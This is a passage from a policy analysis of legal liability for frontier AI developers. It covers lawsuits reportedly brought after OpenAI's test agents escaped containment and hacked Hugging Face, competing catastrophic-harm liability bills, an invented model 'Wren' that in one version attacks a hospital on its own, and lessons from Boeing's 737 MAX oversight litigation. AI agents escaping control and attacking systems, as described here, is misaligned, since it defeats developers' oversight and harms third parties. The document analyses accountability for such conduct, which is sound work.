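OpenAI's position differs from the paint companies' in ways that could help it. The lead was already on the walls of many homes, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a limited number of targets. The wider danger is that other agents will escape in future, which OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent. A court may also doubt that freedom from hacking is a shared public right rather than a right each computer owner holds individually. The state would reply that it cites attacks on several targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the danger continues as long as the testing does. It could also point to OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

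Other courts may rule on similar arguments first. Florida included public nuisance among ten claims in a June suit over ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called the approach unusual. The case mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and a Florida ruling would not bind a California judge.

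### Remedies, SB 53 and OpenAI's answer

The state wants orders that stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

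which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted every person OpenAI misled, as California's Supreme Court did in the encyclopedia case, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Both figures assume that the Foundation is liable too, and the state may have to show what the Foundation itself did wrong.

The profits are equally uncertain because an internal test earns nothing directly. The state would have to connect the violations to sales, perhaps by showing that customers had relied on the safety claims.

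The court orders could matter far more than the money, because a judge who told OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests would be setting a kind of safety standard that SB 53 lets developers set for themselves. Judges have little expertise in containing AI agents, though they could appoint an outside expert to supervise compliance.

Xinhua lists no claim under SB 53, but the state could still rely on the act indirectly, since a violation could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state would need to show that the internal policies it accuses OpenAI of breaking were part of the company's legally binding framework, and OpenAI commits to very little in the document it has designated as that framework.

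Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. These may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary. His point about other labs is a weaker defence, because if every lab knew that agents might misbehave in this way, the attack was easier to foresee.

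In his November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December there was no sign of a ruling in his case or LASST's.

### What the older laws add

Neither plaintiff has to prove that a model crossed a capability threshold, which is an advantage because developers often cannot tell whether one has. The older laws also apply equally to testing and sales, whereas SB 53 required no report of the attack and the EU's rules may exempt research before a model goes on the market.

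But the lawsuits came only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. LASST sued 80 days after the events of July 11, and the state sued 128 days after. If OpenAI had caught the agents as they were escaping, there would have been no break-in to sue over, even if the containment was just as poor. The state could perhaps still have brought its deception claim, but it would first have had to learn of the escape.

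Lawsuits like these depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies they hacked and government evaluators. LASST took much of its account from reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to publish less. Bonta's suit gives developers some reason to disclose more, because he treats OpenAI's silence about other incidents as part of the wrongdoing. A legal duty to report escapes, including those that harm nobody, would leave developers less discretion over what to disclose.

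## Two opposite bills on liability for catastrophic harm

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the lawsuits over it leave open who would pay if a frontier model killed hundreds of people. Two bills from 2026, neither of which is law, give opposite answers. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the developer would pay no matter how careful it had been. Under Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the developer would owe nothing if it had published certain safety documents, followed its own protocol before release, and not caused the harm recklessly or on purpose.

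### The two texts

The institute published its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act; Tsalidis, 2026), on July 24, 2026, as a template with a blank for the adopting state's name. The bill classes the development, training and release of frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous activity", the legal category that covers blasting and the storage of explosives. Courts could in theory put AI in that category without a new statute, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts are generally quite hesitant to add activities to it. Courts also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after selling it. The ARCH Act would settle both points.

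State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. OpenAI supported it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Critics called the bill unusually permissive. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill missed its last committee deadline on May 22 and went back to the Assignments Committee. It will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless someone revives it.

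| | ARCH Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, in one event or over 12 months | 100 deaths or serious injuries |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion over 12 months | At least $1 billion |
| Infrastructure | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Not covered separately |
| Cause of the harm | Any, if the model caused it | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by the model with no meaningful human intervention |
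| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations and capable of catastrophic harm | Trained with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing |
| Developer's liability | Strict | None, if it meets the conditions |

Both bills apply only above a certain level of harm, which has a strange effect in Illinois. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, their families could sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but if the pathogen killed 100, the developer might owe nothing. The best defence is probably that only very large claims could bankrupt a developer and frighten off its investors, though this would be hard to explain to the victims' families.

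The ARCH Act would have the opposite effect, requiring victims' families to prove negligence if there were 99 victims but not if there were 100. It would also make every frontier developer that contributed to a model jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from one of them, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Companies that only use or resell the model would be exempt, and a developer could not require them by contract to cover its losses.

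The drafting is less careful about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable harm in the five years after release, while the general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. Unless the general rule also applies to open-weight developers, they would face narrower liability than companies that keep control of their models.

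### SB 1047 and the SAFE AI Act

Two other bills fall between these positions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Victims could not have sued under the bill. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. For a model trained with computing power that cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53.

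Under SB 1047, courts would also have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a company could not have excused itself by fully following a weak protocol. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

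Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill's requirements were reasonable but insufficient. In a May 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he argued that developers should also be strictly liable for harm that comes from building systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable behaviour. He reasoned that developers will create too much risk if they don't have to pay for it.

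The SAFE AI Act is a federal proposal by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on November 19, 2026, and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so a state could presumably still pass something like the ARCH Act.

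The rule's scope depends on how courts interpret "unintended". Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, so that attack fits the word well. A criminal's use of a model fits less clearly, because the model does what its user wants. If courts considered only the developer's intentions, the rule would cover both cases. If they also considered the user's, it would cover models that escape control and leave misuse to existing law.

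Another House Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted a bill on liability for harm caused by AI agents. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Illinois passed SB 315, the transparency and audit law, instead of adopting strict liability or a liability shield. SB 315 has no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Injured people in Illinois therefore cannot sue under it and still depend mostly on negligence claims.

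### How a breach would count in court

Larkfield, the invented company, began selling its model Wren to the public in May without the promised monitoring, and a gang then used the model to shut down a hospital network.

In a negligence case, Larkfield's finding in March that Wren had crossed a cyber threshold would help the patients' families show that the harm was foreseeable. The company had watched Wren break into a hardened network, so it could hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen a customer using Wren to break into another. The framework would also help the families, because Larkfield itself had judged that a model like Wren needed monitoring.

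Courts usually give a company's own rules less weight than industry standards. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Many American courts admit a company's internal rules as evidence but refuse to treat them as the legal standard of care, since that would leave a company that set itself high standards worse off than one that set none.

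SB 53 could change this in California. A large developer that breaks its framework also violates the statute, and courts often treat a statutory violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the statute is meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Larkfield would argue that SB 53 is a transparency law and was never meant to set a standard of care. If the families won this point, the May breach could matter far more in their lawsuit than in an action for SB 53's $1 million penalty.

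The same documents can protect a careful developer. If criminals got past the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra, the company could point to the outside tests of those safeguards. But it would have more trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because it publicly warned about Astra in August.

A developer that worries about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to look closely for risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do so. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because skipping tests that a careful company would have run can itself be negligent. But the families would then have to prove what those tests would have found, without a report from March to show the jury.

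Under the ARCH Act, Larkfield would be liable even if its monitoring had worked perfectly. Knocking out a large hospital network could count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so the families might not need to show 100 deaths. The breach would hardly affect whether Larkfield had to compensate them, but it could still lead to a penalty under another law. Larkfield would have less reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would no longer decide the case. It would still have a reason to keep few records of how customers used Wren, because they could link the model to the attack.

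Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, makes breaches matter more. It treats frontier models as products and lists a developer's safety protocols and tests among the factors that help a court decide whether a model was defective. Developers would have to keep test results and usage logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume they would have hurt its case.

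SB 3444 would probably not apply to the hospital attack as described, because a gang directed it and there may have been fewer than 100 victims. If Wren had instead chosen the target, carried out the attack alone and killed 150 patients, the case could depend on the developer's records and their dates. Under the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026), a developer keeps its protection only if it "adhered to" its protocol "prior to the release" of the model.

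The bill does not define "release". If the release was in March, when only vetted customers had access, Larkfield had kept its promises up to that point and would not lose the shield because of the later breach. If the release was in May, the breach would remove that protection.

The families could still try to prove that Larkfield was reckless, meaning that it consciously ignored a serious risk. They would have a decent case, since the company knew what Wren could do and knew that the monitoring was broken. Recklessness would be harder to prove against a developer that had tested less and known less, so the shield also gives companies a reason not to look for risks.

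A vague protocol would be the easiest to follow, and SB 3444 calls only for an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches a threshold. A company that promised to "consider appropriate measures" could follow its protocol while doing almost nothing.

A developer with a suitable protocol also counts as having met the bill's conditions if it agrees to be bound by the European Union's Code of Practice, or if it lets a federal agency evaluate its models under an agreement. Read literally, the bill would let a company sign the Code, break it and still claim protection in Illinois, although a court would probably refuse to excuse outright recklessness.

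### When a criminal uses the model

A misuse case requires more than proof of carelessness. In the original version of the attack, the families must also show that the gang would have failed without Wren and that the gang's crime does not break the legal link between Larkfield and the deaths.

On the second point, van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern trend is to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Developers who publish thresholds for criminal misuse have plainly foreseen some of it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they considered such liability bad for society. The answer for AI may well vary by state.

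Whether the gang needed Wren is a factual question, and sometimes the only evidence might be statistical. In the first section's invented example, cybercriminals caused $100 million of harm a year without a model and $300 million with one. The share of the harm due to the model is

($300 million − $100 million) ÷ $300 million ≈ 67%

A civil claimant generally must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a court accepted 67% as the probability in each case, every victim could win, and the developer would pay $300 million although its model had added only $200 million. If the model had raised the harm to $180 million instead, the probability would be 44%, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the $80 million its model had added. Usage logs could often show which attacks relied on the model, but the developer holds them.

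The ARCH Act does not solve these problems. It bars developers from blaming a model for acting on its own, but has no similar rule against blaming a criminal who misused it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives help with a bioweapon as an example, so the institute evidently wants to cover misuse. There is some precedent for such liability. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves deliberately blew up its explosives store. Another court might decide that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm, and a sentence in the bill could have settled the question.

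The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence because only a few companies have access to the facts. That is a good reason to help victims prove causation as well, but the ARCH Act contains no special duty to disclose evidence and no presumption like those in the EU's new product liability rules.

SB 3444 defines causation broadly, but this helps the developer. Its liability shield covers harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", including some disasters in which the model was only one contributor.

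### Harm that exceeds the company's assets

Even a strictly liable company can pay no more than it has. Suppose its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion a year

Suppose also that the company is worth $200 billion and could remove the risk entirely by spending $500 million a year. Society would want it to. But a lawsuit can only take the company's $200 billion, so its own expected loss is

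$200 billion ÷ 1,000 = $200 million a year

and the precaution costs it $300 million more than it saves. The company would have to be worth $500 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

This limit applies to negligence as well as strict liability, and the deterrent may be even weaker than calculated. A company whose model had killed thousands of people would probably lose its customers and its licence to operate even without a lawsuit, so the threat of liability adds little. But executives care about things other than the share price, and some would spend the $500 million regardless.

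Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should supplement regulation but cannot replace it. They add that judges sometimes limit damages for very large disasters because they consider enormous liability unfair, and that a claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. A regulator could require the precaution directly. Supporters of broader liability have suggested several ways to narrow the gap without a regulator.

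### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could make developers buy insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. If the company in the example had to carry $300 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the insurer would expect to pay out $300 million a year and would charge at least that much. That premium plus the company's own expected loss of $200 million would match the cost of the precaution. But the company would have this incentive only if taking the precaution lowered its premium, so the insurer would need enough access to check that the company had taken it.

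Insurers are unlikely to sell that much cover, as Anthropic's warning to prospective investors suggests. Their losses from all natural disasters worldwide have recently been somewhat over $100 billion a year. A smaller insurance requirement would still help pay for moderate disasters and give insurers a reason to inspect developers.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, points out that companies have no reason to insure against harm they will not have to pay for. Requiring them to buy insurance would not fix this, because premiums would no longer reflect the real risk. If Illinois passed SB 3444 and also required insurance, cover for the disasters the bill exempts from liability would be cheap however dangerous the models were.

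The ARCH Act doesn't require insurance and might accidentally forbid it. It voids any contract under which someone other than a frontier developer must indemnify a developer for liability under the act. The clause is meant to protect business customers, but an insurance policy is also a promise to indemnify. A court would probably avoid reading the clause so literally, but the drafters could easily add an exception for insurance.

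### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Weil has proposed that when a minor accident shows a developer ran an uninsurable risk of something much worse, the court should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe, while it still had the money.

In the example, $800 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly harm never reaches the company. Suppose the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. To make up the difference, the court would have to add

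$800 million ÷ 0.1 = $8 billion

for each such accident. A company worth $200 billion can pay that. It would now expect to lose slightly over $1 billion a year without the precaution, so it would spend the $500 million.

However, the punitive damages would be 80 times the actual loss, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio are constitutional. At nine times the loss, they would come to $900 million for each accident and add only $90 million a year to the company's expected costs, bringing the total to about $300 million, still too little to justify the precaution. American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators would have to change that rule for Weil's proposal to cover careful companies.

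There are practical problems too. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. Weil's supporters can fairly reply that the current system effectively sets this part of the damages at zero, which is probably a worse estimate. More seriously, some catastrophes may come without warning. A model that helps terrorists make a pandemic pathogen may never cause a smaller accident that anyone could sue over.

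### Shared liability among frontier companies

Another approach would make all frontier developers pay any damages that the responsible developer could not. This goes further than the ARCH Act's joint liability, which covers only the companies that helped develop the model in question. American nuclear plant operators already pool liability in a similar way, with a limit on what each one owes.

If five companies were worth $200 billion each, they could together pay for the $1 trillion disaster, although it would ruin them all. The company with the dangerous model would still expect to lose only $200 million a year, so shared liability would not directly make it more careful. But its model would also add $200 million a year to the expected losses of each of its four competitors. Because that adds up to $800 million a year, the four would gain by funding the $500 million precaution themselves.

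They would probably prefer to set common safety standards and expel any company that ignored them, or charge it more. Competitors may understand a dangerous model better than any regulator or insurer. But they would need to see each other's secrets to check, and agreements among rivals about when to release products could violate competition law. They might also use safety standards to keep out new companies. A careful company could still go bankrupt because of a competitor it had no power to stop, and it could reasonably ask for that power in return for the liability.

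### The case against broad liability

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard because it takes better account of the benefits that developers create for other people. Suppose a new model would bring society $3 billion in benefits, including $1 billion in profit for its developer, but would also be expected to cause $1.5 billion in harm through misuse. Releasing it would benefit society overall. Under strict liability for all of that harm, the developer would expect to lose $500 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, it could take reasonable precautions and release the model.

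If the total benefits were only $1.2 billion, the example would instead support strict liability, because the release would leave society $300 million worse off but a careful developer would still profit from it under a negligence rule. Courts are much more used to judging whether a company took enough care than whether it should have released a product at all. Defenders of the ARCH Act can also point out that it covers only catastrophic harm, so developers would not face strict liability for every scam or minor hack.

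Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is inadequate as it stands. When a model's behavior closely resembles a serious human crime, he wants courts to let the case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help the victims of a model that broke into a hospital by itself, as in the second version of Wren's attack. He also argues that no form of liability can replace regulation in which the government or independent experts check whether developers are investigating their risks.

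Dean Ball, the policy analyst who defended SB 53's flexibility, would rather rely on contracts than on broad tort liability, which lets injured people sue without a contract. Companies and their customers can agree in advance who will bear which losses, and they know more about the product than a jury does. Under tort law, courts often settle who bears a loss only after an accident, by deciding what would have been reasonable. Developers who cannot predict those decisions may withhold useful products or add precautions that do little except look good in court.

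This is persuasive for a bank that buys access to Wren and has its own lawyers. It does not help the hospital's patients, who never dealt with Larkfield and could not have negotiated with it. The gang is very unlikely to compensate them either. The Future of Life Institute argues that even between businesses, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or repair the model. The institute would void such terms, but a large customer might accept the risk in exchange for a lower price.

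Ball would keep tort law. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law" while adding transparency rules. As a compromise, he has also suggested in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that developers or a standards body could write best practices and that a company meeting them would get a safe harbour.

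Such a safe harbour could be much better than SB 3444 if an independent body wrote demanding standards and checked that companies met them throughout a model's life. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and victims could challenge the protection by showing that a company had not met the standards. If developers wrote the standards, the safe harbour would have the same weakness as SB 3444.

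## Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

The liability bills concern what a developer owes to the people it harms. Under Delaware corporate law, directors may also owe money to their own company if they make no real attempt to supervise it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their businesses through Delaware corporations, and Boeing is also a Delaware corporation. Boeing's directors faced the best-known lawsuit over this duty of oversight after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

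### Two ways to breach the duty

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court wrote that boards did not need to run a "corporate system of espionage", and for decades directors could argue that they had no duty to look for wrongdoing unless something made them suspicious. Allen (1996) rejected that broad reading in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Allen was the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes. The case involved a health care company that had to pay about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that gives them the information they need in time.

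Delaware Chancellor William Allen thought Caremark's directors had probably met their duty to monitor the company. He approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing and the company made some changes, such as a new compliance committee, that he did not consider very significant.

Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, writing for Delaware's Supreme Court, turned Allen's reasoning into the test that courts still use. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

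- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so they never learn of problems that need their attention. Ignoring clear warnings, which lawyers call "red flags", is the usual example.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, some of them connected to a Ponzi scheme. But the bank had a compliance department of 19 people, an officer who briefed the board every year, and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. Although this system worked badly, it existed, and the shareholders lost their case after conceding that no red flags had reached the directors.

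Ordinary carelessness is not enough to make directors liable. Allen reasoned that capable people would be less willing to join boards if a court could later make them pay for an honest mistake, and that shareholders would be worse off with the directors who remained.

Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Large companies routinely do this, so a shareholder who can prove only carelessness will usually recover nothing. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, however. Holland classed a failure of oversight as disloyalty, so, as the corporate lawyer Meson points out, the charter does not protect a director who consciously ignores the duty of oversight.

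A shareholder with good evidence of bad faith may never present it at trial. In a derivative suit the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can bypass the board only if its members could not decide impartially, for instance because too many of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders have to show this with specific facts at the start of the case, before they can question anyone under oath.

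### Safety risks and the duties of officers

Shareholders rarely met these requirements until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the company recalled everything it had sold and shut down production.

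Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the court called food safety "intrinsically critical" to its business. Yet the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The court held that neither was a system for the board itself to monitor safety. It let the case proceed even though nobody had shown that the directors ignored a particular warning.

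It is unclear which risks count as critical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear test in the cases, most of which involve companies that broke laws central to their business. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the claim in 2022, even though the full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. SolarWinds had apparently broken no law by having weak defences, and the facts did not amount to bad faith.

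A January 2023 ruling in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's was the first in Delaware to expressly hold that officers owe a duty of oversight, Goodwin (2023) reports. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, of consciously ignoring red flags about harassment, according to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*. An officer's duty is narrower than a director's and mostly covers the officer's own department, though an officer who learns of a serious problem may have to report it upwards.

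In March 2023, however, the court dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors, finding that they had responded to the warnings. The dismissal also ended the case against Fairhurst, because directors who faced no liability could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue him.

### What Boeing's board did before and between the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the program. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as much like older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines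 a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed such training.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled on the shareholders' suit, *In re Boeing*, in September 2021. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true. They described a board much like Blue Bell's:

- No committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.
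- The board had no regular schedule for discussing safety.
- Managers did not have to send it safety reports, and the ones they did send were occasional and mostly favourable.
- Employees' safety complaints had no route to the board.

Managers had seen signs of trouble with MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the system activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Nothing suggests that the directors heard about the test.

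The directors argued that Boeing had safety reviews below board level and that federal regulators had approved the plane. Zurn rejected this argument, as the court had in *Marchand*, because the directors could not rely on other people's monitoring if they had no regular way of learning the results.

The shareholders' second claim concerned the 19 weeks between the crashes. The board held its first formal call about the Lion Air crash 25 days after it happened, on November 23, and attendance was optional. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the directors that the MAX was safe. They treated the crash largely as a reputational and legal problem, and in February they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. Zurn held that the crash was a red flag that the board had ignored.

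Zurn still needed grounds to infer bad faith, because a board can be slow and complacent without being disloyal. Some of the best evidence came from the directors' public statements. After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead director and later chief executive, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first. The company's records contradicted him. Zurn reasoned that directors who claimed credit for safety oversight they had not done probably knew they should have done it.

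This is a fair inference, but no court tested it at trial. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors complained that the ruling relied on a "partial record" and said the complete transcripts of Calhoun's interviews would help them. They also noted that Zurn had let the claim against them continue but not the one against Boeing's officers.

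The ruling was one of a series in which the Court of Chancery found that independent directors might be personally liable after a "corporate trauma" involving product safety (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, *Boeing*, 2021).

### A settlement that cost the directors nothing

Two months after the ruling, the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, calls it the largest insurer-funded derivative settlement ever reached in the Court of Chancery.

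The directors' insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement, and according to OPB (2021), neither the directors nor Boeing had to contribute. The money, minus legal fees, went to Boeing, and none went to the crash victims' families. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* reports that the shareholders' lawyers asked for nearly $30 million. That would leave the company about $208 million.

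Delaware law generally forbids a company to reimburse its directors for settling a derivative suit, since the company would be paying itself, but it lets the company buy insurance that covers the settlement. Shareholders therefore bear much of the directors' financial risk through the premiums. Insurers may charge more or ask harder questions after a payout like Boeing's, but they usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final judgment. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before trial.

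The governance changes may have mattered more than the money. Boeing agreed that within a year it would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Boeing's new rules require at least three directors to have safety experience at all times and bar anyone from being both chief executive and chair. Boeing also promised to create an ombudsperson role, lasting at least five years, to hear employees' safety concerns. According to Lieff Cabraser, the ombudsperson reports to the company's chief safety officer, so complaints go to management first and may not reach the board.

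### When the company's staff do the regulator's work

The ombudsperson's main task was to protect Boeing employees who certify planes for the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' staff approve parts of a design on its behalf. At the time of the crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 40 people. Boeing paid the employees' salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure" in this work, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

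Delegation is defensible because the manufacturer's engineers understand the plane best and the FAA could not hire enough people to check every part. But it fails when the regulator no longer knows enough to decide what it should check itself. Boeing's engineers had greatly expanded what MCAS could do at low speed, and the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know this, so they allowed Boeing to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

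The FAA also made a serious mistake. A few weeks after the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate did not help much because no rule required grounding the plane above a certain level of risk.

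Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with certification work can face civil penalties.

### How the criminal case ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 they signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which about 70% was compensation for its airline customers and less than a tenth was a fine.

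On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The plane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Nobody died. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

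Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected that it required diversity to be considered in choosing an independent monitor and gave the court too little say over the monitor. Relatives of the victims had wanted him to reject the deal because they hoped for a public trial and harsher punishment. Instead, as Fortune (2025) recounts, the delay helped Boeing by letting it dispute the charge again and negotiate with a new administration. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute.

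| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | In force until the 2024 breach | Judge refused it | Judge dismissed the charge |
| Criminal conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| For victims' relatives | $500 million | Judge would decide | $445 million |
| For airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
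| Spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside check | None; Boeing reports on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant whom Boeing chooses |

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety. He held that he had no authority to keep the case open merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors, FlightGlobal reported. Sack (2025), in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, also concludes that prosecutors have strong discretion and judges have a narrow role. He sees victims gaining influence, though it did not change the result here.

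The 2021 agreement was a weaker deterrent than it looked. It let prosecutors revive the charge if Boeing broke its promises, but when Boeing did, it ended up with another fine of the same size and no conviction. A conviction could have endangered its government contracts, which is presumably one reason both sides preferred a settlement. Any company a government depends on, whether for aircraft or AI models, has some of the same protection.

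### What happened to individuals

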